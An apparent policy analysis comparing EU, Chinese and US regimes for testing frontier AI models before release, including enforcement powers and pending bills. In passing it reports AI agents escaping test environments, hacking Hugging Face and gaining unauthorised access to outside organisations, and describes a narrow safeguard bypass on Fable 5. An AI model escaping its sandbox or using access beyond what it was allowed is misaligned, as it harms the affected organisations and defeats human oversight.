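Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. The chapter exempts a signatory if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It also exempts a signatory that searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

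The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, since the shortage could otherwise delay every release. But the company decides who is qualified, and a company that would rather not be tested has some reason to be too selective. Its search at least leaves a record that the AI Office can examine.

### Similar and updated models

Developers often release smaller or slightly altered versions of a model, and fully assessing each one would be wasteful. The chapter lets a signatory compare such a version with a "safe reference model", for instance one that has already completed the full process with acceptable results. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, and no known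 difference in its design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards seems likely to increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluation for that risk, and its developer does not have to give independent evaluators free access to it after release. The developer must still produce a Model Report but can reuse earlier analysis that remains valid. If the developer later discovers that the reference model was not safe, it must reassess the models that relied on it.

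A new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor should not qualify. It is less clear that the rule works for models that already get nearly everything right on a benchmark. Two models may both score 98% on a test of laboratory knowledge even though one is much better at harder problems the test leaves out. The condition about known differences is meant to catch such cases, provided the developer knows of the difference.

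In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's life. A much improved version of a model already on sale may therefore not count as a new model placed on the market for the first time. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

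The code partly makes up for this. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its justification for release no longer holds. If the reason is a change the company plans to make to the model, it must finish the update before users get the changed version. It then has five business days to send the update to the AI Office. For each of its most capable models, it must also supply a fresh report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

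The developer is again the first to judge whether a change undermines the old justification. An update that gave the model the ability to run long hacking operations ought to trigger a new assessment. In a series of small improvements, no single one might seem large enough to trigger one, and the six-month rule is then the main safeguard.

### Signatories and everyone else

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. According to GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and are carrying it out.

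A signatory may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, but signing does not prove that the company obeys the law. Only harmonised European standards can create a presumption of conformity, and the Omnibus states in its recitals that codes of practice do not.

A company that has not signed the code has the same duties under Article 55, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about them. Article 55 sets no date for demonstrating compliance, so a non-signatory can wait to be asked, whereas a signatory must give the AI Office a report by the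 day of release, with or without the short extension. Non-signatories also face greater legal uncertainty and probably closer attention afterwards.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

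The AI Office's mildest formal power, under *Article 91*, is to request documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can use this power to check compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the EU's scientific panel.

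The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This helps protect the quality of later evidence, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them.

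*Article 93* (European Commission) allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores a request faces a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer.

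Under a less familiar power in Article 5 of the same implementing regulation, the Commission could stop a release in advance. It can order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", only if there is a risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act.

This is still far from approval, because the model can go on sale unless the Commission acts. An alarming test result is not a breach if the developer has dealt with the risk. The Commission would also need to know about the danger in time, but it may not receive the full test results until release or later. A developer might also argue in court that such a strong power needs a basis in the Act itself, and that Article 93 mentions only requests. No court is publicly known to have tested this argument.

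### How the Commission has used its powers

So far, all known formal uses have been requests for information. The AI Office sent the first, titled "Simple request for information", to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

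The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the same date for sending them. More than 30 companies received one. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two separate lines of inquiry, one into the safety of the most advanced models and the other into copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had avoided voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

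In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August round or come after it.

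Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because the OpenAI agent was undergoing a test, while many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. The AI Office may also have relied on the companies to find out what had happened. Gao (高, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

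On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that it had formally evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered an interim measure, asked a developer to withdraw a model or imposed a fine.

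Four months is a short time, and the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". Those talks may have led to unannounced safety improvements, but there is no public evidence that the powers have delayed a release.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can do with the reports it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Thirty-six people could probably read every Model Report from the leading developers, but they could repeat only a few evaluations, particularly if each takes 20 business days.

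### A duty to test, file or seek approval?

The answers to the five questions are different for a developer bound only by the Act, a signatory of the safety chapter, and the provider of a high-risk system.

| Question | Model, under the Act alone | Model, under the safety chapter | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The developer | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | The provider |
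| Who reads it? | The AI Office, if it asks | The AI Office receives it but has no deadline for reading it | The provider itself or, in some cases, a notified body |
| What if it is missing? | The developer risks a fine or a restriction | The same, and the AI Office can see that the report is overdue | The provider may not sell the system |
| What if it is unfavourable? | The developer must mitigate the risk | The developer must hold the model back until it judges the risk acceptable | The provider must correct the system; a notified body can refuse a certificate |
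| What if nobody reviews it in time? | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | The provider waits only if it needs a notified body |

The Act requires developers of frontier models to test them, and the code adds a duty to file for companies that sign it. Neither requires approval. The code is in one way weaker than REACH registration, because an AI developer can file and release on the same day, while REACH includes a completeness check before the company may go ahead.

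In another respect, the code requires more than REACH registration, which a company can complete even for a known carcinogen. A signatory with a dangerous model has to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can later use that argument against the company. This gives the company a reason to be careful even if nobody reads the report before release. However, a later challenge cannot undo the release of an open-weight model.

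## Where have governments held back releases until models were tested?

China requires many generative AI services to pass a set of tests before they open to the public. The United States has no such rule, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to switch off two new models three days after their launch and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says, especially about politics, while US officials worried that a model could help someone hack. The EU's regulator is not known to have delayed any release.

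### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system with local offices. Its legal basis is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from anyone providing a generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly, one that could shape public opinion or stir people to act. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering generative AI to the public.

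China's "filing" procedure is closer to approval than to something like REACH registration. A model has to meet the CAC's standards before anyone can legally launch it, according to China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* also reports that a company must satisfy regulators before offering its service to the public at scale, and describes a cottage industry of vendors who promise to get companies through the process.

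The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company or university does not have to file a model it develops for its own use. A developer that publishes a model's weights without running a public service may not have to file either, although a company that later builds a popular chatbot on those weights would.

### Question banks and pass marks

The tests come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other AI companies helped draft it, along with universities and state bodies.

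The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The questions have to cover 31 listed risks in every language and medium the service supports. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also run at least 1,000 through an automated check that uses keywords and classification models. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines the tested content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company should not be able to pass by adding a filter.

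Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs". Without these, a company could pass by making its model refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

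Because these pass marks are averages, a model can pass while failing completely on one subject. The main bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism. A model that answered all 50 unacceptably and everything else well would score about 97.5% on a bank of 2,000. The refusal test is stricter, but a model could answer all 20 of the required terrorism questions in a bank of 500 and still refuse 96% of the bank. A 90% pass mark makes some sense for offensive or inaccurate content, where each bad answer usually does limited harm. It would be a poor way to test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, because one useful answer could be enough.

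### Political content and catastrophic risk

The first eight risks on the standard's list are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity and spreading obscenity. Nine more concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

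None of the 31 items mentions chemical or biological weapons, hacking or loss of human control. A recipe for a nerve agent would probably fall under the catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit, but testers check only whether forbidden content appears in the answers. The standard does not require them to measure how much the model could help a determined person, as the capability tests required by the EU's code are meant to do. The developer in the earlier pathogen example could pass as long as few of its model's sampled answers contained forbidden content.

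Some of the political tests are broad. China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the bodies central to the drafting had helped to create. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as a form of extremism. The researchers then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised official policy. One question put to three models cannot show how far the filing rules caused the answers, but they are what one would expect from companies preparing for such a test.

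Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously in other documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, which said that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The CAC expanded the warning a year later. In May 2026 it joined other agencies in issuing guidelines for AI agents, under which developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. By September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was reporting a third version of the framework and warnings from the regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

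So far this concern has affected research and guidance more than the filing tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, published a safety report in November 2025 that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it thought the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

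CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). It rated two of them high-risk and nine medium-risk. Non-experts got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. A condition aimed at catastrophic misuse would require this kind of evidence before release, but CAICT collected it from models that were already public.

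The tests may broaden. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a group led by people from state testing bodies, a police research institute and the Shanghai AI Lab first met in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The legal scholar Zhou Hui has proposed a law that would go further, letting the central government suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk. Concordia AI notes that he accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive AI law is needed.

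### How much the filing system catches

According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert puts the total at 796 by 28 February 2026. Another 481 applications, built on models that had already gone through filing, had registered with local offices under a separate procedure. China has therefore shown that a government can make hundreds of AI services take a standard test before launch. It is less clear that it could do the same with the long, specialised evaluations that a frontier model needs.

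The registry contains little information about successive versions of a model. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, it lists general families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one "DeepSeek" entry. Developers were supposed to report updates in a parallel register of algorithms, but only a few did in 2022 and 2023. Under the national standard, providers should repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update and keep a record. A family could therefore pass with a weak early model and later include much more capable ones, with only the company holding the new evidence.

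Many products also seem to reach the public without following the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules. That is about eleven times the number that had filed or registered by February, though many of the 14,000 may have broken rules on content rather than failing to file. Under the Interim Measures, officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are grave. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users, and that app stores must check compliance before listing certain services.

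Because providers send their evidence to the regulator, the public learns little from it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested the others privately, and some must have done so to file with the regulator, but outside researchers cannot check those tests or learn from them when they assess the next model.

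### A voluntary order in Washington

The US government began with a much lighter approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining the most capable models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that officials had planned to sign a stronger version two weeks earlier but postponed it after companies complained of overregulation. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier outline.

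The National Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Linklaters. The government would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then ask whether a model qualified and, if it did, give the government access before anyone else outside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that this access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work.

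The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a selected group that could include operators of critical infrastructure. These partners would get the model before the general public so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order is limited to hacking, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens would not be covered for that reason alone.

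The order sets no consequence if a developer declines to take part or if the government does not finish in 30 days. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that nothing in this section of the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The wording quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says only that "this section" does not authorise such a requirement, which is narrower than the prohibition on licensing that Washington Technology describes. Officials could still use their powers under other laws, and they did so ten days later.

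### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban included its foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

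In the weeks before launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards held up substantially better than those of any previously released model. No tester found a "universal jailbreak", a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards and makes a wide range of hacking abilities available, but Anthropic said at launch that it expected someone eventually would.

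The directive did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of one way to bypass the safeguards, which was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Such requests are hard to police because defenders make them every day. To fix a flaw, a model has to find it, and an attacker can use the same information to break in.

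Anthropic studied a demonstration in which the method had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could discover them without any bypass. It concluded that the finding didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also defended its general approach, which assumes that some attacks will succeed. Anthropic tries to make attacks narrow or expensive, monitors use of the model, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate.

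The comparison with other models is the strongest part of this reply. If GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws when asked directly, an attacker loses little when Fable becomes unavailable. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the demonstration. A bypass that reveals minor vulnerabilities in one program might reveal serious ones in another, and a more capable model would then be more dangerous than GPT-5.5. Somebody would have had to test the bypass on harder targets to find out. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. That is useful evidence, but it comes from the company with the most to lose from the suspension.

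Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. They restrict which people and countries may have a technology, and are not designed to assess whether a product is safe to sell. If Fable really was too dangerous, a ban on foreigners alone would have left it available to American criminals. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic chose to switch the models off completely.

On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how best to release the two models, and that infighting and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing its preparations. The classified benchmark was not due for more than a month, so the government had no agreed way to measure that risk. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

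The lesson for other developers depends on why access returned. If Anthropic first had to block the bypass, the government was demanding a level of resistance that Anthropic suspects no developer can maintain, since every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed by some narrow attack. If officials later decided the finding was minor, customers lost access for 18 days because of a false alarm.

Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

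### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order, until officials cleared the model in July. This was much gentler in form than the treatment of Fable 5, and it avoided taking away a product people had started to rely on. But OpenAI knew while it waited that the same government had just shut down a competitor's models with a letter that took effect the same evening, which made the request harder to refuse.

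The June order called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. The framework might have replaced this improvised handling with a known procedure, but the administration did not publish it. Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, since developers could train on the questions and attackers could learn from them. But officials could publish the procedure, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it, without revealing any tests. China's standard has serious gaps, but its pass mark is available to Chinese companies.

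There was also a dispute over whether Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before launch, should continue to get early access to American models. A tester from outside the US government has less reason to shade its findings to suit American politics, and it may catch something that CAISI missed. But every additional organisation with access to an unreleased hacking model is another place from which it could leak or escape. This is a practical concern because in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got round the restrictions of one of the institute's own test environments, The Straits Times reported.

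### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported the first firm deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

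The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are due. That may be sensible if they spend the first weeks getting to know the companies, but any early findings will rest on criteria that the auditors or their clients choose. Auditing internal controls is also different from assessing the safety of a particular model. An auditor might confirm that a company always runs its tests and reports the results to senior staff, yet have no opinion on whether the latest model should be released. Neither date is tied to a release, so a company could launch a model in December without breaking either promise. The accord adds outside scrutiny of the companies, but these terms do not make release conditional on evidence.

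### De facto licensing?

Critics have called the US approach "de facto licensing", meaning that companies need permission in practice although no law requires it. The administration can cite the text of the June order, which makes participation voluntary and requires no permit.

The charge of de facto licensing fits the GPT-5.6 case better than the Fable 5 case. Anthropic launched Fable without permission, and the government stepped in afterwards, as it might with a faulty car. OpenAI held back a model until officials cleared it, as a licence would require, even if OpenAI could lawfully have refused. Companies also have commercial reasons to agree. TechTarget questions whether the early-access scheme will really be voluntary for companies that work for federal agencies or bid for government contracts, and the leading developers want that business.

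If this was licensing, it lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies. An applicant for authorisation under REACH knows what it has to prove and can expect a reasoned decision. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for weeks and still received a directive that gave no specifics. This supports the Cato Institute's view that informal vetting by the White House is worse than a formal licence. Such vetting is also hard on smaller developers, who are less likely to know which official to call.

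The case for acting anyway is that the danger was close and Congress is slow. On 22 June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A model that runs on its developer's own computers can also be switched off and on again, so a mistaken suspension is expensive but reversible, while waiting for proof of harm could be worse.

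However, a suspension gains only limited time. In the same week as the Five Eyes warning, Axios reported that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, could match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. No American directive can recall a model like that. Defenders can best use the time to repair their systems, which they can do faster with the best models, but the June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from them too. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July when it investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's escaped agents. The Straits Times reports that it used GLM-5.2 for the analysis because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The staged release in the June order, which gives defenders access before the public, handles this problem better than a total shutdown.

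The security case is strong enough to justify some emergency power over models that a developer hosts. It is weaker as a justification for how officials used their power on 12 June, when by Anthropic's account they had offered only verbal evidence of a single narrow bypass. They may have known more than they could safely publish, but they could then have shown it in confidence to Anthropic, the only company able to fix the fault.

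## What do the current proposals require, and who could stop a release?

Researchers were proposing licences for frontier models three years before the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments needed safety standards, a way to see what developers were building, and a way to make them comply. They suggested licensing the release of frontier models as one way to enforce compliance. *Safe before Sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA and recommended approval gates that a developer would have to pass. Most proposals now before US lawmakers are weaker than either. They would require someone outside the company to examine its models or precautions, but usually wouldn't give that examiner the power to stop a release.

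### The state laws

Existing American laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the results. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

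*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This also gives lawmakers more evidence for later rules. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar approach.

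SB 53 makes evaluation evidence only a weak condition of release. The developer must produce the report by release day, but it chooses the tests, and no official has to read the results before release. A company that tests its model poorly but describes the tests accurately meets the reporting duty, unless it promised more in its own framework.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on the three state laws and then add compulsory testing. Once CAISI has enough staff and computing power, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards, assess the risk of the system that customers would use, and recommend improvements.

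CAISI could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not specify the length of the deadline, the threshold or the size of the fines.

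OpenAI's proposal is stricter about government use, where it would come close to a "no data, no market" rule. Federal agencies could not run a frontier model on government systems, or buy products that rely on one for sensitive work, unless the model had been through a recognised safety evaluation.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. With each materially more capable model, they would publish a system card describing the model's abilities and how they tested them. At least every six months, they would publish a report on the overall risk from their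 models, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report would publish a review of it.

Anthropic writes that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers a range of options instead of a single plan. In the main one, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
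- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

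Three of the four situations concern weak evidence, and the last concerns a bad result. A company that skimped on testing could not defend itself by saying that nobody had found a problem, so this approach removes much of the reward for ignorance that Wagner described. Its weakness is that the model with the missing evaluation may already be public when the agency acts, because the system card is not due until the developer releases the model, and the ban applies to *further* models.

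### Two bills in Congress

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a partly classified testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. Those who did not comply could not release the system, and publishing the weights would count as release. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

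Under the senators' bill, the department would test a system, give the developer a report and recommend ways to contain any risks, but a bad report would not stop the release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a model could not be deployed until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria.

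The text does not clearly require the developer to wait for the tests to finish, either. A company that has enrolled and answered every request seems to have complied. The Energy Secretary might argue that taking part means staying until the tests end, and a court would then have to decide. The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements it recommends.

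The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the bill grew out of a broader package called the Great American AI Act.

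The bill's duties increase with a company's size. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it by release day, much as in California. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would also have to publish a risk framework, undergo an annual outside audit, and regularly send the government summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an IVO. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

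One clause resembles REACH registration in that it bars a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model without a current statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, but no safety data.

### What an IVO could do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. An IVO would judge whether a company's whole system of precautions, including those for internal deployment, was adequate, and report at least every six months. The government would receive the report at the same time as the company, so the company could not ask for changes first. The company would then have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the proposed fixes were good enough.

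These reports follow the calendar rather than the release schedule, so a developer could release a new model between two of them. The IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that a new model had invalidated its earlier conclusions. The Under Secretary could also order an assessment after a major change, but neither step would hold back the model in the meantime.

Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release on grounds of imminent danger. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human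 oversight or help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could replace it with a final order only by making a full written finding while the provisional order was still in force. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A model could therefore be unavailable for up to 135 days before the first renewal. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

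The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The clause would also bar states from making outside certification or approval a condition of release, though the bill would not create a federal approval system. OpenAI also wants a single national law to replace the state ones, while Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

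### A proposal for approval

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes full pre-release approval. A reviewer would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?" before launch, and a model that failed would stay unreleased. The reviewer could be CAISI, with its funding raised from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, or a licensed IVO. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get access before the public, and decisions would be temporary and reversible as far as possible.

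Sexton's main criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it "never" requires anyone, whether an IVO or an official, to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked. This is correct, since the Secretary may issue an order but does not have to consider each new model. However, the memo has a large gap of its own, as it sets no compute threshold or fines and does not say whether a developer could go ahead if the reviewer was late, as chemical companies could under the 1976 American law.

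### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, with no further action by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the Senate, negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

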